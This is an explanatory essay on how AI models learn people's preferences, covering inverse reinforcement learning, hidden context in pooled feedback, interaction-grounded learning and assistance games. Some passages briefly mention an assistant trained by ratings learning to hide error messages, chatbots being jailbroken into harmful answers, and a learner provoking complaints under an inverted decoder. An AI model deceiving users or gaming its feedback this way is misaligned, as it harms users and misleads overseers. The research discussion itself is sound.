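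If the assistant only needs to learn which route the commuter prefers, this bias is harmless, because it shrinks the gap between the routes from 40 points to 24 but leaves the north route ahead. The preference would reverse if the commuter registered failures as successes more often than they registered real successes as successes. The ambiguity matters once the assistant has information of its own. For example, if roadworks close the north route and traffic data show that a third route is punctual on 50% of days, the biased commuter should take the third route, because the south route is really punctual on only 40% of days. The accurate commuter should take the south route, which is punctual on 54% of days.

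The theorem applies only if the assistant sees nothing but choices. An assistant with a record of arrival times could compare it with the commuter's behaviour. Biechy and colleagues think deployed assistants cannot observe true outcomes, and they worry that relying on users' own reports would reinforce the bias. That seems right for a user who asks for advice about a friendship, but too pessimistic for commuting or for code that can be checked with tests.

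### Exposing confirmation bias

The commuter's bias is fixed: it stays the same whatever they believe. People with confirmation bias discount bad news more heavily the more confident they already are. In Biechy and colleagues' model, such a user registers every success, but registers a failure with probability at most

C × (1 − expected success rate)^p

where C is positive and p is greater than 1. With C = 1 and p = 2, someone who expects an option to succeed half the time registers at most 25% of its failures. Someone who expects it to succeed 90% of the time registers at most 1%.

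This can lead people to settle permanently on an inferior option, which happens with positive probability under a mild condition on their initial beliefs about the alternatives. In a simulation with four options and 1,000 choices, biased users had 17 times the regret of unbiased ones.

An assistant can expose the bias by making the favoured option fail repeatedly. Suppose a user's belief about an option is equivalent to having seen five successes and one failure, so they expect it to succeed 5/6, or 83%, of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user has a tally of 5 successes and 17 failures and expects success 23% of the time. A user who counts every failure as a success has a tally of 21 successes and 1 failure and expects success 95% of the time. If both users expect the alternatives to succeed 33% and 38% of the time, the unbiased user will probably switch and the biased user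 will almost certainly stay.

Biechy and colleagues proved that a long enough run of failures makes the chance of misclassifying the user as small as desired, provided that the user is confident enough for the strength of the bias. For the beliefs above, the proof guarantees at most 10% error after 260 failures, but 16 were enough in simulation. That simulation used an extreme bias, with parameters implying that the user overlooks more than 99.9% of failures from the start. The test also worked for much weaker biases than the proof covers, until the two kinds of user became too alike to tell apart.

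Forced failures may reveal nothing about a fixed bias. If v = 0, the user recognises every failure as a failure, just as an unbiased user does, so the test does not help tell the two apart. The commuter has v = 0.3, so after ten forced delays they would remember about three punctual arrivals, whereas an accurate commuter would remember none. The two commuters' choices should therefore begin to differ, but nobody has proved how many delays it would take to tell them apart. It is also unknown whether an assistant could detect confirmation bias by observation alone, since the proof that choices reveal nothing covers only fixed biases.

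The test also harms the user, because the navigation assistant would have to make someone late for work 16 days in a row. A gentler version causes a failure only when the user chooses the option voluntarily. It takes 27 rounds, but unbiased users suffer 9.6 failures on average instead of 16.1. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures far too disruptive for real use, and say that assistants should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend tests in low-stakes settings, with the user's consent and evidence the user can check. They also note that a user who persists may simply be right, and that detecting a bias doesn't correct it. A log of arrival times would probably help the commuter more than 16 deliberate delays.

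### Which errors in the model matter

Most designers assume a model of the person and fit it, rather than learning the planner or testing for biases. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the model still let an assistant infer an accurate enough reward function from behaviour over time. They assume unlimited observations and apply two standards of accuracy. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to favour the same best behaviour as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. The table shows what their theorems imply when the assistant assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational.

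| How the assumption is wrong | Best behaviour correct? | Whole ranking correct? |
|---|---|---|
| β is wrong | Yes | Yes |
| β varies between situations | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| The person errs in another way, but takes the best action most often in every situation and never rules an action out | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| The discount on later rewards is wrong | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
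| The assumed effects of actions are wrong | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

A wrong β is harmless here because it changes only the scale of the rewards, not their order. In the earlier example, a wrong β left the assistant 99.8% sure of a falsehood, but that assistant had seen only three choices. With many more, it would have ranked the user's true favourite first.

Systematic errors are also tolerable up to a point. If a user favours the draft at the top of the screen but still picks the better draft more often than not, wherever it appears, the assistant eventually learns the right favourite. If the bias is strong enough that a worse draft wins most of the time, the assistant learns the wrong one. The assumption that people behave perfectly, by contrast, is not robust to any error.

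The last two rows of the table are more worrying, because nobody knows exactly how much a person discounts the future. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, in the worst case, even a tiny error in the discount rate can make the inferred reward function about as far from the truth as an unrelated one would usually be. That distance is about 0.5 on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank behaviour the same way, to 1, where they rank it in the opposite order. In 2022 Skalse and Abate had expected a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct results.

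For example, suppose a user can publish a report today or spend today editing and publish a better version tomorrow. Publishing today is worth 9, editing is worth −8, and the better version is worth 20. Tomorrow's rewards count for 0.90 of today's, so editing first is worth −8 + 0.90 × 20 = 10, which is 1 more than publishing now. The assistant wrongly assumes a discount of 0.91. Since it can learn only the difference of 1 from the user's choices, it could conclude that editing is worth −172 and the better version 200, because −172 + 0.91 × 200 is also 10. But at the true discount, these rewards make editing first worth only 8, so publishing now, at 9, looks better.

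If the assistant plans with the same wrong discount in the same circumstances, it will still recommend editing first, because the two errors cancel. The wrong discount causes problems when a developer later corrects it or passes the inferred rewards to another system. The rewards must also be very large. In this example, an error of 0.01 reverses the conclusion only if the better version is worth more than 100, so an assistant that knew this to be implausible would be safe. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the restriction must not exclude the true reward function.

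Errors about the effects of actions do harm because behaviour reveals only an action's average reward, as with the meeting requests. In a simplified version of one of Skalse and Abate's examples, a person pushes a cart to the right across ice, and it goes straight, veers up or veers down with equal probability. They enjoy the diagonal moves, worth 2 each, and dislike going straight, worth −1. The average is 1, so they push right. An assistant that believes the cart always goes straight will wrongly conclude that they like going straight.

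Skalse and Abate also proved that small errors in the observed behaviour itself, such as those from having too few observations, can lead to an entirely wrong ranking. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between their options. Two such people behave almost identically even if their slight preferences are opposite, so a small error can cause one to be mistaken for the other. This mistake counts as a complete failure because the measure ignores how strong the preferences are, but it would do them little harm.

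These problems with discounting apply to assistants that infer goals from how someone works over hours or days, but not to chatbot reward models that score whole answers and learn from comparisons between them.

### One reward function for many people

Pooling people's feedback creates a mismatch even if each person is perfectly consistent. Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's choices but is not given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. A single user's feedback can also have hidden context, for example if they want short answers on weekdays and long ones at weekends but the assistant does not use the date.

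Suppose a chatbot can answer a medical question in three ways. Answer A gives a recommendation, B gives a recommendation with reasons, and C gives only the reasons. Sixty percent of users prefer A to B and B to C, and the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A. Users always choose the answer they prefer, and the developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair. The last column of the table gives the scores that best fit the pooled choices under the Bradley–Terry model, with C's score set to zero.

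| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B gets the highest score, and the fitted model predicts that B beats A in 58% of comparisons, but B actually wins only 40% of them. More data would not fix this mismatch, because it isn't due to chance. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores must rank the answers by their actual average win rates. This average is the Borda count up to rescaling, which doesn't affect the ranking.

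Answer C influences the result even though everyone prefers B to it. Without C, the only comparison would be between A and B, and A would win. The pooled ranking therefore depends partly on which poor answers happen to be in the dataset.

Whether B should win depends on how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose A, B and C are worth 10, 1 and 0 to a 60% majority, and 0, 2 and 1 to the minority. Then A is worth 6 to the average user and B only 1.4. If they are instead worth 2, 1 and 0 to the majority, and 0, 10 and 9 to the minority, A averages 1.2 and B 4.6. Each group makes the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, for this reason, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons with hidden context.

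They also show that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average value if, roughly, people's departures from the average are independent from one answer to the next and equally variable for every answer. Careless mistakes may meet these conditions, but departures that arise because two groups of patients have different needs do not.

Siththaranjan and colleagues partly address this problem by training reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range signaling possible disagreement. They tested this on a dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, with no label showing the reward model which criterion applied. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Judging each answer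 by the low end of its predicted range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Such a model can make an assistant more cautious about divisive answers, but it cannot identify which answer a particular user would want.

### Preferences that fit no reward function

In the medical example, the fitted scores were misleading but still produced a ranking. Sometimes the pooled choices have no consistent ranking. Suppose a third of users prefer A to B to C, a third B to C to A, and a third C to A to B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses these win rates to show why no reward function fits them exactly. Under Bradley–Terry, with β = 1, each two-to-one win implies a score gap of ln 2. But the gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A must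 add up to zero, and these add up to 3 × ln 2. The best fit gives all three answers the same score.

A more powerful reward model can make this worse. Dong and colleagues proved that a reward model's avoidable error has two parts. One comes from treating different answers as the same, and it shrinks as the model draws finer distinctions. The other comes from cycles, and finer distinctions can increase it by revealing cycles among answers that a cruder model would treat as the same. In their experiments, which included rankings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate level of detail often gave the smallest total error.

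Each person in that cycle still has a consistent ranking, but Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that individuals may lack one too. Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A reward function assigns a number to every outcome, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Someone torn between a job near their family and a more interesting job abroad may neither prefer one nor value them exactly equally. If they valued the jobs equally, a small pay rise for one would make them choose it, but often they would still be torn. Spizzirri concludes that assuming a utility function is a normative commitment, and a mistaken one.

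The standard technical reply is to keep a separate score for each value and discard an option only if another is at least as good on every score and better on one. Spizzirri accepts that this is an improvement but points out that the assistant must still choose among the remaining options by weighting the values, picking arbitrarily, or asking the person. Spizzirri argues that asking about every decision is impractical and that the answers need interpretation like any other feedback. This objection is serious for a highly autonomous system that makes thousands of decisions, but much weaker for an assistant that drafts emails and could ask only about the rare choices where its user's values conflict. Spizzirri also allows that a fixed specification is often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision.

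Another reply is to give up the single score. Several methods that Dong and colleagues cite go beyond the Bradley–Terry model because scores cannot represent cycles. A model that directly predicts which of two answers people will prefer can represent a cycle, but it doesn't settle which answer the assistant should give. A more modest reply is that a reward function only has to work within the assistant's job, since someone who cannot rank liberty against equality may still have clear preferences about the length of an email.

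The assistant would still need to recognise when its user is torn. A person who can't decide between two jobs may lean towards each about half the time, and an assistant using a Boltzmann model will infer that the jobs are worth about the same to them, as it would for someone who doesn't care. But the torn person wants to make the decision personally, while the indifferent one would be happy for the assistant to choose. In principle, a small improvement to one job would distinguish the two people, since the indifferent person should then prefer that job. But a person with a low β would also respond only weakly, so the assistant would first have to know how noisy the person's choices are.

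## Proofs: learning from signals whose meaning nobody has specified

The feedback discussed so far has had a roughly known meaning. A designer might misjudge how noisy a user's choices are, but still knows that picking a draft counts in its favour. For some signals, the designer doesn't know even that much. When a prosthetic arm reaches for the wrong cup, its wearer's muscles or brain may react, but the sensors record only a string of numbers. Engineers usually collect labelled examples from each wearer to train a system to interpret the signals, and often have to start again when a sensor shifts or the signals change.

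*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) asks whether an assistant could learn without labels. In each round, the assistant observes a context, such as a spoken request, and picks one of K actions. It then receives a signal, such as a gesture, a sound or a brain reading. The action also earns a reward that the assistant never sees, 1 if the person approves and 0 if not. The assistant has to learn a *decoder*, which estimates from the signal whether the person approved, and a *policy*, which picks an action for each context. It has to learn them together, because it can't judge its actions without a decoder and has no labels to check the decoder against.

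Without further assumptions, this is impossible. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, give the example of a signal that merely repeats the context and the action. Two people with opposite wishes would then send identical signals, so any method that served one of them well would fail the other. The 2021 paper assumes three things:

1. The signal carries information about the hidden reward.
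2. Given the hidden reward, the signal does not depend on the context or the action. A user who whistles when pleased whistles in the same way whatever they asked for and whatever they got.
3. Random actions usually fail.

### Deriving the objective

Suppose a smart speaker can play ten radio stations, and only one suits each request. Its owner whistles when it plays the right station and clicks their tongue when it plays a wrong one, but the speaker isn't programmed with the meaning of either sound.

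Let V(π) be the share of rounds in which policy π earns the hidden reward. The decoder ψ gives each signal a score between 0 (disapproval) and 1 (approval), and V(π, ψ) is the average score when the speaker follows π. Choosing the policy and decoder with the highest average score would not work, because a decoder that scores every signal as 1 would get the highest possible score even if the speaker had learned nothing. Xie and colleagues therefore subtract the average score under a policy known to be bad, such as choosing stations at random.

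Let ψ₁ be the decoder's average score for signals that follow a success, and ψ₀ its average score for signals that follow a failure. Because the signal depends only on the hidden reward, ψ₁ and ψ₀ are the same for every policy, which gives

V(π, ψ) = V(π) × ψ₁ + (1 − V(π)) × ψ₀

V(bad, ψ) = V(bad) × ψ₁ + (1 − V(bad)) × ψ₀

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

V(π, ψ) − V(bad, ψ) = (V(π) − V(bad)) × (ψ₁ − ψ₀) = (V(π) − V(bad)) × Δψ

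The speaker can estimate the left-hand side from signals alone. The right-hand side contains the quantity the speaker cares about, V(π), multiplied by Δψ, which measures how well the decoder separates success from failure. The decoder that labels every signal as approval has Δψ = 0, so it now scores zero.

The derivation depends on the independence assumption. If the owner whistled more loudly for jazz than for news, ψ₁ would change with the policy, and the difference would no longer split into two factors. The assumption that signals are informative guarantees a decoder with positive Δψ. But a bad policy with an inverted decoder can also score well, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The assumption that random actions usually fail rules this out.

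With ten stations, a random choice succeeds 10% of the time. The right policy with the right decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. The worst policy, which always plays a wrong station, scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1 with a decoder that takes clicks for approval. The speaker can raise the share of whistles from 10% to 100%, but can raise clicks only from 90% to 100%. The whistle must therefore be the approving sound, because it is rare under random choice and better choices can make it common.

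With two stations, random choices succeed half the time. The right reading scores (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5 and the inverted reading scores (0 − 0.5) × (−1) = 0.5, so the speaker can't tell approval from disapproval however long it listens. The same reversal made a chess player who wants to win indistinguishable from one who wants to lose but is bad at it. The assumption about random actions provides the outside knowledge needed to break the tie, and it is a fairly modest assumption.

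Xie and colleagues proved a regret bound for a speaker that begins with enough random choices and then alternates between random choices and its best policy so far. Its regret over T rounds grows only like T^(2/3), so its average regret goes to zero. The number of random choices it needs at the start grows with the inverse square of the margin by which the right reading wins, so a narrow margin requires many more of them.

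### Experiments with handwritten digits

In the first test, the learner saw an image of a handwritten digit and guessed which of the ten digits it was. It then received another image as its signal, a handwritten 1 if the guess was right or a 0 if it was wrong. The learner was not told what either image meant. After 60,000 random guesses, its policy identified 82.2% of digits correctly, averaged over 16 runs. A learner that saw the reward for each guess reached 85.6%, and one that saw the correct label for every image reached 90.6%. Hiding the reward lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points, although the signals in this test were unusually clean.

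This task also has a simpler solution: sorting the signals into two groups by appearance. Xie and colleagues proved that sorting can't work in general, using ten versions of the task. In version 3, for example, a correct guess produces an image of a 3, and a wrong guess produces one of the other nine digits at random. When the learner guesses at random, every digit appears 10% of the time in all ten versions, so no method that uses only the signals can tell the versions apart. Interaction-grounded learning can, because it also uses the contexts and actions, and only one digit becomes more common when the guesses improve.

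In practice, the training procedure often settled on the inverted reading, even though that reading scores lower. The researchers restarted runs whose score stayed too low. They also tested the decoder on the signals that followed random guesses, and reversed it if it classified more than half of them as approval. The program, like the proof, therefore relied on the assumption that random actions usually fail.

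Xie and colleagues acknowledge that independence is the most restrictive assumption. They consider it reasonable for a smart speaker that listens for a user's personal sounds of approval, but not for raw brain recordings, in which each reading resembles the one before. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, therefore look for a decoder that makes the signal as independent as possible of the context and action once the decoded reward is known. Without noise, their method matched the original on the digits, at about 82%. When they replaced 10% of the signals with misleading images, some of which depended on the digit or the guess, it reached between 65% and 74%, which was better than the original method, but results varied widely from run to run.

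### Signals that also reflect the action

If a screen shows a patient the number 7, the patient's brain responds to seeing a 7 as well as to whether 7 was right. The 2022 paper by Xie, Saran and colleagues allows the signal to depend on the action in any way, as long as the context affects the signal only through whether the action was right. The original method can fail badly when the signal depends on the action. In the paper's example, ten contexts are equally common, there are ten actions, and the signal is the number of the action, plus one if it was correct (10 plus one counts as 1). The right policy scores 0 under the original objective with any decoder, because it produces each signal 10% of the time, just as random choice does. Always choosing action 1, which is right in only one context, produces the signal "1" 90% of the time, compared with 10% for random choice, so it scores 0.9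 − 0.1 = 0.8 with a decoder that treats "1" as approval.

The new method handles each action separately. For the action "show a 7", it trains one function to predict success from the context and a decoder to detect success from the signal. It trains them so that their outputs vary together more in real rounds than in rounds where the contexts and signals have been shuffled. Only the hidden reward can link context and signal, because the action is fixed and the context doesn't affect the signal in any other way.

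This leaves one unresolved reversal for every action instead of one overall. For each action, the designer therefore has to know a way of choosing it that succeeds clearly more or clearly less than half the time, and know which. Choosing actions at random is enough if no single action is right in most contexts. The method also requires a decoder that can infer the hidden reward perfectly from the signal and the action.

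| Task | Reward visible | Original method | Action-inclusive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271 classification datasets | 58% | 16% | 36% |
| The 83 of these with at least 70,000 examples | 58% | 12% | 50% |
| Simulated brain scans, 1% noise | – | 33% | 89% |
| Simulated brain scans, 10% noise | – | 33% | 64% |

On the classification datasets, the signal was the action and the reward, side by side. The original method did worse than always giving the same answer, which was right about 25% of the time. The new method did better but needed a lot of data. In the brain-scan task, a simulator based on real recordings produced the responses of a person who imagines a 7, an 8 or a 9 and then sees the assistant's guess. The original method stayed at chance. Because the responses were simulated, the experiment shows only that the new method can separate two mixed signals when they mix as they do in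 the simulator.

### People who signal in different ways

Recommender systems have the opposite problem, because the same signal can mean different things from different users. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, cite one study in which users clicked on news articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time, and another in which older users clicked more than three times as often as younger ones. The researchers allow the signal to depend on the context, which includes the user. They assume instead that each user expresses satisfaction in the same way for every item.

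Their decoder predicts the action from the signal. Suppose a recommender shows one of five articles at random, and the reader likes only one of them. Before any signal, each article has a 20% chance of being the one shown. A sign of approval raises the liked article's probability to 100%. A sign of disapproval rules that article out and raises the others to only 25% each. More generally, if random items fail more than half the time, a sign of failure can at most double the probability of any item, so a signal that more than doubles it must mean approval. The reasoning applies to each user separately, so two users can give the same signal opposite meanings. In a simulation with 100 users and 100 words, half the users gave every word the reverse of its usual meaning, and the method sorted both the users and the words correctly.

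Real users are often indifferent. If they feel that way about most items, approval and dislike are both rare, so rarity no longer identifies approval. On data from a commercial image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, a version with only two states, success and failure, drew 34% more dislikes than the existing system. Maghakian and colleagues therefore added a third state, dissatisfaction, and specified in advance one signal that is never positive, such as a dislike or an angry reaction. With this version, clicks rose by 7%, likes by 3% and dislikes by 7%, all within the margin of error. These figures support only a tie with the existing system, although the paper describes the new version as outperforming it. A tie is still useful, because engineers had tuned the existing system's reward by hand.

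The researchers also simulated news recommendations for readers of five American outlets on Facebook. Systems that maximised emoji reactions or comments served some groups well and others badly, while the three-state method served all five well. But the simulation generated each reader's signals only from the reader's type and hidden satisfaction. This built in the independence assumption, so the result can't show whether that assumption holds for real readers.

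These were experiments without guarantees. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gave the first proofs for signals that depend on the user. In its version of the assumption that random actions usually fail, two conditions must hold in every context. The success rates of the K actions must add up to at most α, for some α below K/2, and the best action must succeed at least a fraction θ of the time, for some θ greater than α/(K − α). With five actions and α = 1, the best action must succeed more than 25% of the time.

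They also found a weakness in the sharp cut-off between approval and disapproval. The assistant estimates the probabilities from limited data, and a small error near the cut-off can turn a 0 into a 1. They replaced the cut-off with a gradual slope that may underestimate the reward of inferior actions but is exact for the best one, so the best policy still ranks first. Regret again grows like T^(2/3). On handwritten digits, with signals that depended on the digit shown, the slope gave 90.3% accuracy and the sharp cut-off 89.4%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

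### Longer exchanges and real brain signals

An assistant that books restaurants may have to ask a question before it acts, and the customer reacts only to the final booking. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the most recent extension, covers such sequences. The signal may depend on the context, the situation in which the exchange ends, and the reward. Once these are fixed, it must not depend on the earlier steps or the last action.

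Some exchanges reach a dead end where every action is equally bad, such as when a chatbot can only say "I don't know". Signals from a dead end can't show how bad it is, because there is no better action to compare with, so the designer has to supply its value. The assistant also needs extra practice in reaching each situation, which worsens the regret bound to T^(3/4). In a test on about 3,700 restaurant and film bookings, with one clarifying question before each booking, the average reward rose to 0.95 out of 1. A language model wrote the faulty questions and bookings that the assistant had to avoid.

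Robotics researchers had worked on learning a task and the meaning of instructions together since at least 2011, as the references in *The Open Vault Challenge* (2019) show. A later study in that tradition, *Self-Calibrating BCIs* (Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo, 2025), used real brain recordings from 29 participants, who kept a face in mind while other faces appeared on a screen every half second. For each of many candidate faces, the study's program tests how well the brain responses predict the distance between the faces shown and the candidate, compared with the same responses in scrambled order. It takes the candidate with the best result to be the face in the participant's mind. In a check with 53 people, the generated faces were indistinguishable from the true target.

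Here the designer assumes that brain responses vary with a face's similarity to the target, and that faces closer together in an image generator's internal space look more alike to people. The designer doesn't have to tell the program what any response means, or that most faces aren't the target. The researchers ran the program on recordings pooled from all the participants and rearranged around new targets, so nobody has yet controlled it in real time.

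### A chat assistant

A user's words depend on the topic and on the answer. Someone whose code now works may write "it compiles", which nobody would write about a recipe, so the original independence assumption fails. The action-inclusive version fails too, because "it compiles" reflects the question as well as the answer. That version also requires many observations of each action, and a chatbot rarely gives exactly the same answer twice.

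The personalised version comes closer, because the context can include both the user and the question. But it requires the reply to reveal nothing about the answer except whether the user liked it, and complaints often repeat what was wrong. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the assistant picks at random from Canberra and four wrong cities. The reply "Sydney isn't the capital" raises the probability that the assistant answered Sydney from 20% to nearly 100%, so a decoder that applied the doubling rule literally would count the complaint as approval. If every complaint names the wrong city the assistant gave, all five answers look equally good to the decoder. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that learning is intractable when signals can depend freely on both the context and the action.

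In a chat experiment in their 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues took 20,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For each question, a large model wrote one good answer and a very small model wrote four bad ones. The large model then replied to each answer as a satisfied or dissatisfied user. The assistant used half the questions to learn a decoder and the other half to learn which answers to pick, and its true reward rose even though it never saw a label. The replies could mention details of the answers, so some dependence on those details may be tolerable. But the replies came from a model told to sound pleased or displeased, and real users often don't make their opinion so clear. The experiment also guaranteed that random choices would usually fail, because four of every five answers were bad.

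That assumption is probably also false for a current chatbot. If 80% of its candidate answers satisfy the user, the right reading scores (1 − 0.8) × 1 = 0.2, and the inverted reading scores (0 − 0.8) × (−1) = 0.8. The assistant would learn to provoke complaints, because complaints are rare and it can make them common. A designer who knows that most answers are good can reverse the decoder, as the action-inclusive method allows. This is harder if the chatbot is right 90% of the time about cooking and 20% about tax law, because the designer then has to know which topics it usually gets right.

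A chat assistant seldom has to learn the meaning of feedback from nothing, since most words have a shared meaning. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) also hides the reward, but assumes that the assistant can already interpret what the user writes. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) specifies the meaning of only one action, copying an answer. It assumes that users copy an answer only if they like it and also bother to respond, so a copy means approval, while the absence of one is ambiguous. These assumptions can be wrong too, but they seem a better starting point for chat than treating "thanks" as a word with no known meaning. Interaction-grounded learning looks more useful for signals without a shared meaning, such as gestures and brain readings, or for a user who writes "fine" only when annoyed. Finding out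 how well ordinary replies work as training data requires studying conversation logs.

The proofs also assume that the person's way of signalling never changes. But the owner of the smart speaker might notice that it keeps misunderstanding them and start whistling more clearly. Xie and colleagues mention that a person could adjust their signals to help the assistant, but leave that case to future work.

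## Game theory: a person and an assistant who adapt to each other

When the smart speaker's owner starts whistling more clearly, they are choosing a signal for its effect on the device. The device could in turn interpret the whistles better if it accounted for the fact that the owner was trying to be understood. A theory that treats the person as a fixed source of feedback leaves out both adjustments.

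In an *assistance game*, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, which only the person knows at the start. The assistant learns about it by watching what the person does, and both try to maximise the total reward over the game. Alan Fern and others described such a model in 2014. The best-known version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in 2016.

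The assistant's payoff in this game is the person's actual reward, regardless of what the person thinks of its work. RLHF could train an assistant to hide error messages, but in an assistance game hiding them brings no benefit unless the user is really better off. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which presents an assistant trained for the video game Minecraft, therefore argues that assistance games remove incentives for deception. This is true of the ideal game, but a developer with only users' ratings to train on can't use the actual reward as the assistant's payoff.

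### Why the assistant asks

Rohin Shah, who led a 2020 comparison of assistance games with ordinary reward learning, explained the difference on the podcast TalkRL. In ordinary reward learning, one part of the system estimates the reward function and a separate part then acts on the estimate. In an assistance game, a single planner does both, so it can plan to learn more later.

In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask about the filling and finish the pie. A system that must settle on its estimate of what she wants before it acts cannot make this plan.

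Suppose the right pie is worth 9 to Alice, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the wait and the question reduce the value to her by 1. If the three fillings are equally likely, guessing gives her 3 on average and asking gives her 8. But if her second and third choices are each worth 8.5, guessing gives her about 8.7, and the robot should bake without asking. The robot asks only when the answer is likely to improve the result for Alice by more than asking lowers it.

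This also keeps the questions relevant. A separate learning module has reason to ask about anything the reward function covers, including, in Shah's example, where Alice would like to hide if Martians landed. A planner that expects no Martians can leave that question for later. It can also learn during a task, for instance by seeing Alice collect ingredients and fetching the mixing bowl in response. It also has reason to examine the kitchen for signs of what people want before anyone arrives, as Shah argues in the dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*.

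Ordinary reward learning is the special case of an assistance game in which all the communication happens before any of the action. Alternating between short periods of learning and acting doesn't provide the benefits of the full game, because learning and acting are still planned separately. But solving the full game is intractable for all but small problems, because an ideal assistant has to keep track of every reward function Alice might have and plan for everything it might learn about them.

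### Doing the task or teaching it

Since the person benefits when the assistant understands what they want, they have a reason to act in ways that show it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a *literal* person, who simply does the task, from a *pedagogic* person, who acts so that an assistant watching them will learn what they want. It also calls an assistant literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person the assistant assumes it is watching.

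In one example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass, and it watches a person choose a path. A literal person is equally likely to take either route if the grass is allowed, and takes the pavement if it is forbidden. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, starts with even odds. When it sees the person take the pavement, it raises its belief that the grass is forbidden to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%. A pedagogic person would always cross the grass if it were allowed, to show that it was. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, therefore becomes certain from the same walk that the grass is forbidden. Each inference is correct for the kind of person the robot assumes.

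### A ceiling on what a literal assistant can learn

Sometimes a literal assistant learns too little to be of any use. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other. The person places a third block, and the robot finishes the structure with a fourth. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side of the tower, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. The analysis has four levels of reasoning:

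1. The literal person places a block as if working alone. For the wide shape, they have to place it at the side. For the tall shape, the side and the top are equally good, so they choose each half the time.
2. The literal assistant assumes a literal person and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.
3. The pedagogic person predicts how the literal assistant would respond to each placement and picks the one with the better result.
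4. The pedagogic assistant assumes a pedagogic person.

Let b be the assistant's initial belief that the person wants the wide shape. A literal person places the block at the side with probability 1 if they want the wide shape and ½ if they want the tall one. After seeing a block at the side, the literal assistant's belief in "wide" is therefore

b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.25, this probability is 0.5/1.25, or 0.4. The assistant still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts on top instead, the assistant becomes certain that the person wants the tall shape, because no literal person who wanted the wide shape would start there. It then adds a block at the side and completes the tall shape again. A person who wants the wide shape has no move that will get it. The same happens whenever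 b is below 1/3, because 2b/(1 + b) is then below one half.

The formula is a ceiling because it already assumes that the person never makes a mistake, so raising the assumed β cannot push the belief any higher. More generally, suppose that k moves are equally good for the goal the person has, and that all of them are among m equally good moves for a rival goal. One such move can then raise the belief to at most

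m × b / (m × b + k × (1 − b))

If the rival goal has nine good moves and the person's own goal has only one, the assistant's belief in the person's own goal could rise from 0.25 to 0.75 when the person makes that move, because someone with the rival goal would seldom have picked it. If the two goals have exactly the same good moves, the belief doesn't change.

### How pedagogic reasoning removes the ceiling

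The pedagogic person imagines a literal assistant that chooses by the Boltzmann formula and so sometimes makes the less promising placement. With b = 0.25 and β = 1 for this imagined assistant, it would respond to a block at the side by adding another at the side about 40% of the time. It would respond to a block on top by adding one at the side about 88% of the time. The person's average rewards are then:

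| Shape wanted | Person starts at the side | Person starts on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall | 1.20 | 1.76 |

A pedagogic person who wants the wide shape should start at the side, and one who wants the tall shape should start on top. Someone building the tall shape alone could start equally well in either place, but starting on top makes the goal clearer to an assistant. A pedagogic assistant that sees a block at the side can therefore conclude that the person wants the wide shape, even if it thought this very unlikely at first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such an assistant *corrigible* because the person can always steer it towards what they want.

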